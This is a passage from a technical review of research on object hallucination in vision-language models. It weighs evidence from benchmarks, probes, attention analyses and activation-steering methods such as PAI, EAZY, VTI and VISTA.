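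Causal-LLaVA only approximates this. It stores an average vector for each object class, and attention modules in the projector and the last transformer layer add a mixture of these vectors to the current state. The mixture depends on the current input, which brings back some of the dependence on $X$ that the formula is supposed to remove.

In the plots for the retrained model, the table and the objects that often appear with it are completely separate by the last layer, but hallucinations fell only slightly. CHAIR_S went from 33.0% to 30.9% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and from 52.1% to 51.4% for LLaVA-1.5, with slightly higher recall for both. If the entanglement in those plots were the main cause of object hallucination, removing it should have helped much more. The cause of even this small improvement is unclear, because the new modules add parameters and Hu and colleagues report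 no control model with the same number of extra parameters in ordinary modules. For the original LLaVA, they also changed the batch size and learning rate of the first training stage.

### Testing models on their own training images

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do on images they have already trained on. Their benchmark, POPEv2, uses the same kind of question as POPE, which several of them helped create. They took 500 images from COCO's 2017 training set, which many LVLMs train on, and picked one object in each that filled between 5% and 25% of the picture. They then copied each image, covered the object in the copy with a black rectangle, and had human annotators check that it was no longer visible. The model has to say whether the object is present in each version.

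| Model | Says "yes" when the object is visible | Says "no" when it is masked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answers that about half of the masked objects are present. Larger models aren't reliably better, and in the Qwen2-VL family the smallest model answers that masked objects are absent more often than the larger ones do.

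Masking changes only the image, so the experiment shows that the surroundings are often enough to produce a "yes". This may not be the same error as reporting a bench that isn't there in an ordinary photograph. A black rectangle at the end of a dog's lead hides something, and "yes" may be a sensible guess when the question is whether the image contains a dog.

The masked images alone also do not show that familiarity makes hallucination worse. To test this, Li and colleagues built a matching test from COCO validation images, which LLaVA-1.5 had not seen in training, and the model got a higher F1 on them than on the training images. This is one comparison with one model family. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse on a different task. When asked to name objects marked with red boxes, most models did slightly better on images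 from the training sets. It is therefore unsettled whether training on an image makes a model more likely to hallucinate about it. Training on an image does not reliably prevent hallucination, however, because LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates heavily when it describes its training images, even though the captions it was trained on contain almost no hallucinations as measured by CHAIR.

### Where the bias sits in the network

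Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the language-modelling head, the matrix of vectors $u_w$ that scores the next token. To test this, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's hidden states. They trained the probes to detect dogs from the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B on thousands of ordinary images, then tested them on 177 images in which a black rectangle covered the dog. The least accurate probe on the image states was right on 168 images (94.92%), while the model's own yes/no answers were right on 143 (80.79%). Because the probes recovered the right answer from the hidden states more often than the model gave it, Li and colleagues concluded that the head was failing to use information the hidden states contained.

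The inference is not conclusive. A probe shows that the hidden states contain information, not that the rest of the network could use it in that form. The probes average over many tokens, but the head receives only the last token's state, so information could also be lost before reaching that token. The correct answer is "no" for all 177 images, so if the black rectangle biased a probe towards "no", the probe would look accurate without detecting whether the object was present. The test also covers only one object class and one model.

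A second observation suggests that the head associates objects that often appear together. For an image of a person and a remote control on a bed, the head gave "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than other absent objects. But the head computes its scores from the hidden state, so an association from an earlier layer would also raise these scores.

Li and colleagues next tried to remove the bias with a method they call Obliviate. The model describes its training images again, and a script compares the result with the reference captions and picks out the clauses that contain hallucinated objects. Further training then minimises

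$$-\sum \log p(\text{correct text}) + \lambda \sum \log p(\text{hallucinated clauses}),$$

which makes those clauses less likely while preserving the model's general ability. Only the head changes, about 2% of the parameters.

On POPEv2, the share of masked objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected rose from 49.0% to 84.2%. The published scores imply that its recall for visible objects fell from 95.4% to about 82%, so some of the gain came from saying "no" more often. But accuracy rose from 72.2% to about 83%, which that shift alone would be unlikely to produce. On Object HalBench, a caption test similar to CHAIR, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 46.7% to 34.7%. Newer models improved much less on captions; Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, went from 15.7% to 15.3%. At the largest $\lambda$ tested, LLaVA-1.5 occasionally repeated itself, as models do when steered too strongly.

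Obliviate shows that changing the head can reduce hallucination, but not that the error began there, because a change to the last step can compensate for an error made at any earlier one. In Causal-LLaVA, the projector module helped more than the last-layer module, although both effects were small. Used alone, the projector module lowered CHAIR_S from 33.0% to 31.9%, and the last-layer module lowered it to 32.7%.

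Activation patching can give better evidence about where in the model hallucination arises. It copies the activation of one component from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to five LVLMs on adversarial POPE questions and found a similar pair of pathways in all of them. Suppressing the pathway associated with hallucination reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points, which is direct evidence that the components in that pathway contribute to wrong answers. The paper describes its results as consistent with a mechanism that develops during training, but patching a trained model can't identify the training examples responsible. Neither Causal-LLaVA nor Obliviate runs the decisive test of co-occurrence, which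 would be to train the same model twice, once on ordinary captions and once on captions with the usual object pairings broken up.

### Why errors grow later in a caption

Longer captions contain more hallucinations, as the CHAIR and AMBER results showed, partly because added text can introduce new errors but can't remove earlier ones. Under greedy decoding, a caption cut off at 64 tokens is the beginning of the one cut off at 512, so CHAIR_S can only stay the same or rise with the token limit. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports such a rise for LLaVA-1.5, and *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports one for limits from 128 to 1,024 tokens. Having more text doesn't by itself explain why the errors concentrate in the later part of a caption.

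One proposed cause is that the model relies less on the image as it generates more text. Excluding the prompt, LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens make up 90% of the sequence after 64 tokens of text and 53% after 512. The image doesn't necessarily lose influence as its share of tokens falls, since attention heads can still focus on it. Chen and colleagues found that the image always received less than 20% of the attention weight in LLaVA-13B, but that hallucinations were only marginally more common when this weight was lower.

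Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinations also cluster towards the end of the short descriptions written by models such as BLIP-2, which is a problem for this account because so little text hardly dilutes the image. Another explanation is that descriptions usually begin with the main subject and reach small or doubtful background objects last. In Chen and colleagues' task, the user, not the model, chooses five objects and their order, and the model names them. An object's position in the answer made almost no difference to hallucination. However, five names are a very short text, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in long descriptions.

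Earlier mistakes can also produce later ones. For example, a model that describes a nonexistent table may then mention chairs as well. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls this snowballing. In one condition of their experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with the correct ones. On unseen images with five different kinds of object, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6 from 10.2% to 13.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version, from 8.4% to 14.8% in the 13-billion one and from 14.4% to 17.9% in the 34-billion one. On images from the training sets, though, the largest version's accuracy fell from 33.9% to 25.3%.

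Correct text can also mislead a model. In another test, four marked objects belonged to one class and the fifth to a different one, for example four apples and then an orange. When the first four answers were filled in correctly, LLaVA's accuracy on the fifth object dropped to almost zero because it nearly always repeated the earlier class. It named the same objects correctly 23% of the time when asked about them alone and 19% of the time when they came first. The image was the same throughout, so the preceding text must have caused the drop. LLaVA was misnaming real objects here rather than inventing objects in a free description, but the errors show how strongly text can override the image.

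*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) studies a setting closer to ordinary captioning. Changing either the image or the text the model worked from made hallucinations appear earlier in its responses. The number of tokens alone cannot explain this, so the content of the context matters as well as its length.

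## Causes in the image features and in attention

A language prior causes a hallucination only when information from the image fails to override it. That information reaches the caption only through the attention heads, so it can fail to override the prior because the heads put too little weight on the image tokens, or because they attend strongly to image tokens that carry the wrong information. Researchers disagree about which of these causes most object hallucinations.

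### The attention-deficit hypothesis

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, argued that models neglect the image. They tested three early models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. Whenever a caption contained a hallucinated object, they removed the image, gave the model the instruction and the caption up to that object, and let it continue. GPT-4 then checked whether the next ten tokens mentioned the same object. The models produced the same object without the image in a substantial share of cases, which the researchers called "text inertia". They also found that LLaVA's image tokens receive little attention relative to their share of the input.

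Text inertia shows that the preceding text was enough to produce the object, but the model may still have used the image when it had one. The test also left out correctly named objects, many of which a model could guess from the preceding text too.

Their method, PAI, raises the attention scores of the image tokens. If $s_j$ is a head's score for image token $j$ before the softmax, PAI replaces it with

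$$s_j' = s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|.$$

Here $\alpha$ scales attention scores, not a steering vector. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies that patch's weight relative to any text token by $e$, or about 2.7. Because of the absolute value, a score of −2 rises to −1, so that patch's relative weight is also multiplied by $e$, even though the head had given it very little weight. PAI makes this change for the newest token at every step and skips the early layers. It then applies a mild form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts a fraction of the model's text-only prediction.

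For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, the results depended heavily on $\alpha$ (all scores in percent):

| $\alpha$ | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 for objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |

Almost all of the effect comes between 0.4 and 0.6, and part of it comes from captions that mention fewer objects. If precision is roughly one minus CHAIR_I, these scores imply that recall fell from about 68% without PAI to about 62% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.6. At 0.7 the output became so unbalanced that Liu and colleagues ended the experiment. On POPE, where the answers are too short for much text inertia, accuracy rose by only about a point.

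Two of their other results fit the hypothesis poorly. Subtracting the text-only prediction, the part of PAI aimed most directly at text inertia, made almost no difference in LLaVA. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, CHAIR_S stayed between 23.4% and 25.0% as the subtraction was strengthened tenfold. MiniGPT-4 was far more sensitive. Its CHAIR_S fell from 21.2% to 8.4%, but its F1 also fell, from 70.3% to 64.3%. They also added a constant 1.0 to the score of every image token, which again multiplies each patch's weight relative to the text by $e$. CHAIR_S rose from 46.2% to 52.8% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and from 44.0% to 46.6% in the 13-billion one, although it should have fallen if the model simply needed to give the image more weight. How the extra attention is spread over patches, heads and layers seems to matter more than the total.

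*Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) departs further from the hypothesis. It describes two attention patterns that accompany hallucination, one with too much weight on the text and one with too much on the image. Its method is meant to balance attention between the text and the image.

### Position and repeated mentions

If a lack of attention to the image causes hallucination, the model should attend less to the image when it writes a hallucinated object than when it writes a correct one. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HaloProbe* on LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 COCO images. For each object word, they averaged the attention to the 20 most-attended patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Across all object words pooled together, correct objects had more image attention than hallucinated ones, consistent with the hypothesis.

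But attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position, the hallucinated words had at least as much image attention as the correct ones at most positions. Repetition also distorts the comparison. The model attends to the image more when it first mentions an object than in later mentions, and captions repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones.

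The table illustrates this with invented data for 100 correct and 100 hallucinated object words. Each cell gives the number of words and their average image attention.

| Place in caption | Mention | Correct objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | First | 60 words, 0.22 | 20 words, 0.22 |
| Early | Repeat | 20 words, 0.14 | None |
| Late | First | 10 words, 0.12 | 80 words, 0.12 |
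| Late | Repeat | 10 words, 0.08 | None |
| All | All | 100 words, 0.18 | 100 words, 0.14 |

In the bottom row, hallucinated objects receive less attention on average than correct ones, but they receive more among early words alone (0.22 versus 0.20) and among late words alone (0.12 versus 0.10). This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Among first mentions at the same place in the caption, there is no gap. In the real data, the gap also largely disappeared once Zohrabi and colleagues held constant both position and whether the mention was the first.

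Comparing words at the same position could hide some of the effect of attention if longer text reduces attention to the image and this reduction causes hallucination. But attention also varies between words at the same position. If low attention caused hallucination, the words generated with less attention to the image should be hallucinated more often, and on these averages they are not.

A few heads could still matter without showing up in the averages. HaloProbe itself is a small classifier that predicts whether an object word is hallucinated from the attention of every head in every layer, the word's position, repetition, and the model's confidence. It was right for 90.0% of object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, while labelling every object correct would be right for about 84.6%. A better measure here is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct object above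 a randomly chosen hallucinated one. HaloProbe's AUROC was 93.5% with all the inputs and 82.8% without the attention data. The pattern of attention across heads therefore helps to predict hallucination, but this doesn't show that it causes hallucination.

Raising attention to the image can reduce hallucination even if low attention didn't cause it, just as retraining the output head can compensate for an error made earlier. When Zohrabi and colleagues ran PAI themselves with greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 51.6% to 34.5% and its F1 rose slightly. Shikra's CHAIR_S fell only from 53.0% to 49.9%, much less than the drop from 51.2% to 37.6% in the original paper.

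An attention intervention also had side effects on 500 LLaVA captions. The longest repeated stretch of text in a caption grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average. Captions grew from 91 to 96 tokens but used fewer different tokens, 49 instead of 54. One description of a rice dish ended in an endless loop of "rice pilaf". CHAIR doesn't penalise such repetition as long as the caption mentions no invented object.

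### What the attended patches encode

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, examined LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 COCO images. When the model wrote an object word, its attention went through four stages:

| Layers | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Both image and text |
| 3–19 | Mostly text |
| 20–27 | Mostly image |
| 28–32 | Back towards text |

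Attention to the image was very low for other words after the first two layers. In layers 20 to 27, it was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. This comparison doesn't appear to control for position in the caption, but position probably distorts it less than in earlier layers. Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention in the last ten layers stays fairly stable as the caption grows, and that it is sometimes higher for hallucinated objects than for correct ones.

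To find out what the attended patches encode, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020 for text-only models. Normally, the model uses the vectors $u_w$ only after the last layer, to score possible next words. The logit lens applies them to a hidden state at an earlier layer, in this case the state of image patch $j$ at layer $\ell$:

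$$p_j^{(\ell)}(w) = \operatorname{softmax}_w\left(u_w \cdot h_j^{(\ell)}\right).$$

If "suitcase" gets the highest probability, the patch's state already points towards that word. This reading is approximate because the model learned the vectors $u_w$ for last-layer states, and an earlier layer may store the same information in a form that these vectors do not detect.

The image comes before the caption in LLaVA's input, so the caption can't influence the hidden states of the image patches. If a patch decodes to the wrong object, the error was present before the model started writing the caption.

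When LLaVA correctly wrote "suitcase", the image patches it attended to most decoded to word pieces such as "suit" and "lug" (as in "luggage"). When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that did not decode to a phone. Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that flags an object word if none of the most-attended patches decode to anything similar in meaning. It reached an F1 of 0.79, against 0.68 for an earlier detector that adds up image attention over layers 5 to 18. This supports their claim that what the patches encode matters more than how much attention they get, but the comparison does not test attention in later layers.

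They then masked the patches that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27 and had the model describe the image again. If the hallucinated object disappeared from the caption, they attributed it to visual uncertainty. In one case, a round, ceramic-looking area had led the model to write "bowl". If the object remained, they attributed it to the contextual prior. For example, the model may keep mentioning a microwave in a kitchen without one while its attention moves to other patches, even though those patches can decode to objects that are present. Visual uncertainty accounted for about twice as many hallucinations as the contextual prior.

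The two groups need different remedies, so the method keeps the mask only for visual uncertainty. For the contextual prior, it mixes the logit-lens scores of the most-attended patch into the scores for the next word, which makes a real object encoded there more likely. The method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 49.8% to 26.8%, while AMBER's Cover score stayed at about 51%. PAI, which boosts attention to the patches, reached 29.8% in the same comparison. With 500 images, the three-point difference is too small to show that correcting what the patches encode works better.

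### Removing a few image tokens

Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, traced individual hallucinations to a few image patches. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis as having apples and oranges. The researchers took the 14 image tokens that got the most attention when the model wrote the two false words and replaced them with vectors of zeros. The new caption no longer mentioned apples or oranges, and it now included the kiwis. Replacing only three of the tokens, all from an area showing papaya, had the same effect.

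Che and colleagues used the attention in layer 15, which falls in a stage that Wang and colleagues describe as mostly attending to text. The two findings are compatible because Che and colleagues measured the share of image attention that fell inside the named object's bounding box, not how much attention the image received overall. That share was highest in layer 15 and was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25.

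For a larger test, they collected 200 COCO images on which LLaVA reliably hallucinates. GPT-4o flagged likely errors, and human annotators identified 284 false objects. Replacing the five most-attended tokens for each false object removed 74% of these objects from the captions and cut the share of captions with any hallucination from 100% to 32%. Replacing eight tokens removed about 80%. The same procedure removed only about 10% of real objects, mostly small ones or ones at the edge of the image.

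Any change to the input can change the caption, so a doubtful object may drop out by chance. The test with real objects shows that disturbing a few tokens doesn't remove just any object. But it is an imperfect control, because a real object usually covers many patches and has stronger support to begin with. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen image tokens would be a better control, but Che and colleagues don't report that test. They did try other replacements for the original tokens. Copying in a neighbouring token still removed 61% of the false objects, so blanking isn't essential.

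On ordinary images the effect was smaller for LLaVA-1.5. EAZY must first identify the false objects, by removing the most-attended tokens for every object mentioned and noting which objects disappear. It then removes only the tokens linked to those objects, about nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576 on average. CHAIR_S fell from 49.6% to 38.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 32.8% to 26.8% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 55.8% to 26.6% for Shikra.

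Blanking the same places in the original image, or in the vision encoder's output, worked about as well as blanking the image tokens. This result doesn't rule out the encoder as the source of the error. If the encoder misreads a papaya as an apple, covering the papaya in the photograph removes the misreading too. Che and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the error comes from the image itself and has little to do with the encoder or the projector.

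The fruit-stand example also complicates the account in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. Under the logit lens, the three papaya tokens decoded to "apple" and "orange", the hallucinated objects. Because the patches and the caption agreed, a detector that looks for disagreement between them would have missed both hallucinations. At least two kinds of visual error therefore seem possible. A patch's state may already encode the wrong object, or it may encode nothing clear and later processing produces the wrong word. This single example doesn't establish how common the first kind is, and Che and colleagues note that the logit lens does not find all the tokens responsible.

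### The 80% estimate for visual bias

Che and colleagues attribute an estimated 80% of object hallucinations mainly to visual bias, 8.6% to the language prior, and 11.4% to other factors. They use "visual bias" to mean ambiguous or misleading image content, together with a poor match between visual and text features.

The estimate comes from adding enough noise to the 200 images to obscure most of their content, then having LLaVA-1.5 describe them again. It counts a hallucination as stable if it appears in both the original and new captions. Only 20% of hallucinations were stable, and the estimate attributes the other 80% to visual bias. EAZY could not remove 43% of the stable hallucinations, which is 8.6% of all hallucinations, and the estimate attributes these to the language prior. The remaining 11.4%, which EAZY did remove, are labeled "other". This category includes imbalances in the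 training data, although the experiment did not test for them.

The 80% share attributed to visual bias depends on the amount of noise. The stable share kept falling as the noise increased, so less noise would have given visual bias a smaller share. The figure also depends on the total used to calculate the percentages, which is unclear in the paper. Most hallucinations in the noisy captions were new. If the total includes them, the 80% includes errors that the noise created.

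A more basic problem is that noise removes the context on which a language prior depends. A model might hallucinate a microwave because it has just described a kitchen. With enough noise, it no longer describes a kitchen or mentions a microwave, so the method classifies the error as visual bias. The text-inertia test, which keeps the preceding caption and removes the image, could attribute the same error to text. Removing image tokens raises a similar problem. In one of Che and colleagues' examples, the model attended to a baseball when it hallucinated a baseball glove. The two objects don't look much alike but often appear together, so the baseball may have triggered an association learned from training data.

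The 80% and the two-to-one ratio from the masking experiment therefore estimate different quantities. Both suggest that changing the image often removes a hallucination, but they don't measure how often a language prior contributed to it.

### What each account predicts for steering

Adding a vector to a hidden state can indirectly increase attention to image tokens, because attention heads compute their scores from hidden states. If hallucination comes from too little attention to the image, successful steering should raise measured attention to the image and help most in long captions, where that attention has fallen furthest.

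HaloProbe's results suggest that increasing attention uniformly would help little, because the overall amount of attention barely distinguishes real objects from hallucinated ones. Editing particular heads is more promising, provided that the heads whose attention predicts hallucination also help cause it. Zohrabi and colleagues leave the model unedited and use the classifier to mark doubtful objects, which GPT-5 then deletes from the finished caption. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 51.6% to 17.6% with almost no change in F1. The method needs labelled training data and a second, much stronger model, but it sets a high standard for steering methods.

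If Wang and colleagues are right, hallucinations with different causes need different edits. When an image patch is ambiguous, the edit should change the image tokens or what the attention heads read from them in layers 20 to 27. When the contextual prior overrides good visual evidence, the edit should strengthen that evidence where the model chooses the next word. A method that handles only one of these cases should leave many hallucinations of the other kind uncorrected.

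EAZY suggests an earlier, more local edit, at a few image tokens that differ between photographs. A fixed vector added while the model writes can't target the papaya patches. It could make the model less likely to name any object on weak evidence, but recall should then fall along with CHAIR. A fixed vector is more likely to work if the errors share a direction across images, as they might if they came from unstable vision-encoder features or from a general tendency to rely on context over the image.

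## Adding a fixed steering vector

The simplest form of steering uses one precomputed vector for every image, usually a difference between two averages. If $P$ is a set of examples that show the wanted behaviour and $N$ a set of examples that don't, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h^{(\ell)}(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h^{(\ell)}(x).$$

Each example contains many tokens, so researchers also have to choose which token's hidden state to use. Each combination of layer and token gives a different candidate vector. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), some researchers keep the candidate with the strongest or clearest effect on the model's behaviour, while others choose using a statistic, such as the similarity between candidates.

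### Unstable image features

Liu, Ye and colleagues proposed in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2024) that errors in different photographs share a cause, an unstable vision encoder. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately and then only briefly together, so the language model may react to changes in the encoder's output that are unrelated to what the image shows. To look for such changes, they made 50 noisy versions of each image and measured how much each feature of the encoder's output varied between them. Most features were stable, but about 15% varied considerably.

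They then averaged the encoder's output over several noisy copies and gave the language model the average. Hallucination fell as the number of copies grew, whatever type of noise they used. Noise without averaging tended to increase hallucination, so the noise itself didn't help. This fits the EAZY experiment, in which most of the hallucinations in captions of noisy images were new.

However, averaging smooths every feature, so the experiment doesn't show that the unstable 15% cause the errors. Averaging also removes detail, and a linear probe that classified images from the averaged features was right only about 62% of the time. A model that receives less detail may name fewer objects, which would also reduce hallucination. Averaging only the unstable features would be a more direct test.

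### How VTI builds its two directions

Running the encoder many times for every new image is slow. Liu and colleagues therefore computed the effect of averaging once, on 50 example images, and added it as a vector when processing new images. They combined this with a second vector for the language model and called the method VTI (visual and textual intervention).

For the visual direction, they masked random patches of each example image in $m = 50$ different ways. If $C_i(x)$ is the $i$-th masked copy of image $x$, the change at layer $\ell$ and patch position $t$ of the encoder is

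$$\Delta_{\ell,t}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_{\ell,t}(C_i(x)) - h_{\ell,t}(x).$$

Principal component analysis then reduces the 50 changes at each layer and position to a single direction, $d^{\text{vis}}_{\ell,t}$, which can differ from the direction of their average. Suppose there were only two images, with changes (3, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (3, 0). If principal component analysis uses the changes as they are, it gives (1, 0), the direction of the effect that masking has on both images. Standard versions subtract the average first and give (0, 1), the direction in which the two changes differ. The paper's formula is compatible with either version.

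The amount of masking is also unclear. The description of the method mentions masking "a few patches", but the appendix gives a mask ratio of 0.99. If that is the share of patches hidden, each copy of an image in LLaVA-1.5 shows about six of its 576 patches, and roughly 60% of the patches don't appear in any of the 50 copies. The direction would then come from comparing a complete image with nearly blank ones, which is hard to describe as smoothing out mild noise.

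The textual direction comes from pairs of captions for the same 50 images, one accurate and one falsified. Liu and colleagues made the false captions using Zhou and colleagues' method for LURE. GPT-3.5 listed objects that often appear with those in the true caption, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote a new description that included one of these objects and one from a list of uncertain objects. The model then processed each caption together with its image. Liu and colleagues subtracted the false caption's last-token hidden state from the true caption's, and again used principal component analysis to obtain one direction per layer, $d^{\text{text}}_{\ell}$.

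When the model receives a new image, VTI adds both directions at every layer:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, d^{\text{vis}}_{\ell,t} \quad \text{(vision encoder)}, \qquad h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \beta\, d^{\text{text}}_{\ell} \quad \text{(language model)}.$$

The encoder edit applies to all patches. Neither edit needs a second forward pass, so the added computation per token is one vector addition at each layer. Liu and colleagues searched ten values for each of the two strengths, from 0.1 to 1.0. They used the same directions for every task, but set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for CHAIR, where they wanted to keep captions at a similar length, and 0.9 for both on the other tests. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for the search.

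### What VTI changes

On 500 COCO images, each direction reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations on its own, and the two together reduced them further (all scores in percent):

| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 |
| Visual direction only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 |
| Textual direction only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 |
| Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 |

Captions became about 8% shorter, but recall did not fall, so the model wasn't simply leaving objects out. For InstructBLIP, CHAIR_S fell from 54.0% to 43.4% and recall from 71.1% to 70.1%. The benefit may not carry over to newer models. Wu and colleagues tested VTI on Qwen2.5-VL for the REVIS paper, and CHAIR_S rose from 31% to 35%.

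On POPE, VTI raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. Some of LLaVA-1.5's gain came from reduced object hallucination, since the published precision and recall imply that its false positives on the 1,500 adversarial questions whose correct answer is "no" fell from about 365 to about 225.

Qwen-VL's scores imply the opposite. On the random version, its recall rose from 71.7% to 78.8% while its precision fell from 96.0% to 93.7%, so its false positives rose from about 45 to about 80. They also rose on the popular and adversarial versions. VTI made Qwen-VL more likely to answer "yes", which improved its accuracy because it had been missing many objects that were present. By POPE's definition of object hallucination, Qwen-VL hallucinated more with steering than without.

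VTI also raised LLaVA-1.5's average score on MMHal-Bench from 1.99 to 2.90 out of 6 and lowered the share of hallucinated responses from 62% to 51%. The benchmark has 96 questions, so this is about ten fewer hallucinated responses. With OPERA, a decoding method that revises its choices when attention patterns suggest hallucination, the share was 56%, or about five more responses than with VTI.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the visual direction makes the encoder more stable, and found that with VTI, features varied less under all five types of image corruption they tried. Adding the same vector to every corrupted copy leaves the differences between the copies unchanged, so the reduction must come from how later layers process the shifted states. The cause may be that CLIP rescales its hidden states to a standard size inside every layer. If the added vector makes the states longer, rescaling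 also shrinks the differences between them. Any sufficiently long vector could have this effect, even one unrelated to stability.

Adding the textual direction increased attention from generated words to the image and reduced their attention to other text. The attention-deficit hypothesis predicts this, but HaloProbe's results suggest that the extra attention to the image may be a side effect rather than the cause of the improvement.

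### VISTA: a new vector for each image

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, kept the idea of a constant vector but recomputed it for each image. Their method, VISTA, runs the model on the prompt with the image and again without it, then subtracts the hidden states of the last prompt token:

$$v^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}(\text{image and prompt}) - h^{(\ell)}(\text{prompt only}).$$

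The vector stays the same while the model writes its answer, but it can contain information about the photograph. This makes it more flexible than VTI's vector, but it may also strengthen the model's errors. If the model already mistakes a papaya for an apple, the difference between the two runs will include the apple.

VISTA adds the vector at every layer and then restores the hidden state's original length:

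$$h' = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}\,(h + \alpha v).$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $\alpha v$ is (3, 0), the sum is (6, 4), and rescaling it to the length of $h$ gives about (4.2, 2.8). The first entry has grown, but the second has shrunk even though the steering vector is zero there. Rescaling therefore prevents very long hidden states but weakens whatever else they contain. Concept information seems to survive a change of length. In seven language models, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes could detect concepts almost as well after all states had been scaled to the same length, and did little better than chance from the lengths alone.

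VISTA also changes how the model scores the next word. It computes scores from each of the five layers before the last one, averages them, and mixes the average into the final scores with a weight of 0.3. Li and colleagues added this step because words for objects and their properties tended to rank highest just before the last layer, while the last layer favoured words such as "this" and "a". In an ablation with the same weight, CHAIR_S was 42.8% with five layers and 62.0% with one.

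The steering vector is used because information from the image fades as the model writes. For 500 COCO images, GPT-4o sorted object words by whether the model had named the object correctly, hallucinated it, or left it out although it was visible. As a caption went on, the words for visible objects sank in the model's ranking of possible next words, and those for hallucinated objects rose. Part of this pattern would appear even if no information faded, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption and their words have to rank highly there. Words for the unmentioned objects ranked around 5,000th out of 32,000, well above the middle but far from being the model's next choice.

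Li and colleagues chose a steering strength for each model using 100 separate COCO images. With greedy decoding, VISTA lowered CHAIR_S from 46.4% to 20.4% for LLaVA-1.5, from 35.2% to 19.8% for MiniGPT-4, from 56.8% to 31.4% for Shikra and from 38.0% to 27.4% for InstructBLIP. PAI reached 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5 in the same comparison, but 500 images are too few to distinguish this from VISTA's result. A poorly chosen strength clearly lowered F1 for the objects mentioned.

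On POPE, Li and colleagues reduced the steering strength from 0.17 to 0.01 for LLaVA-1.5, because a one-word answer leaves no time for information to fade. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.2% with greedy decoding and from 81.3% to 85.4% with sampling. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding without steering achieves most of the larger gain. VTI's unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scored only 79.8% on the same benchmark, about five points below Li and colleagues' greedy baseline. VTI's 86.5% would be an improvement of less than two points over that higher baseline.

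VISTA took about 36 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with about 29 for the unmodified model and about 58 for PAI and visual contrastive decoding. With VISTA, LLaVA-1.5's total score on the full set of MME tasks rose slightly, from 1,752 to 1,772.

### Activation Steering Decoding: two opposed passes

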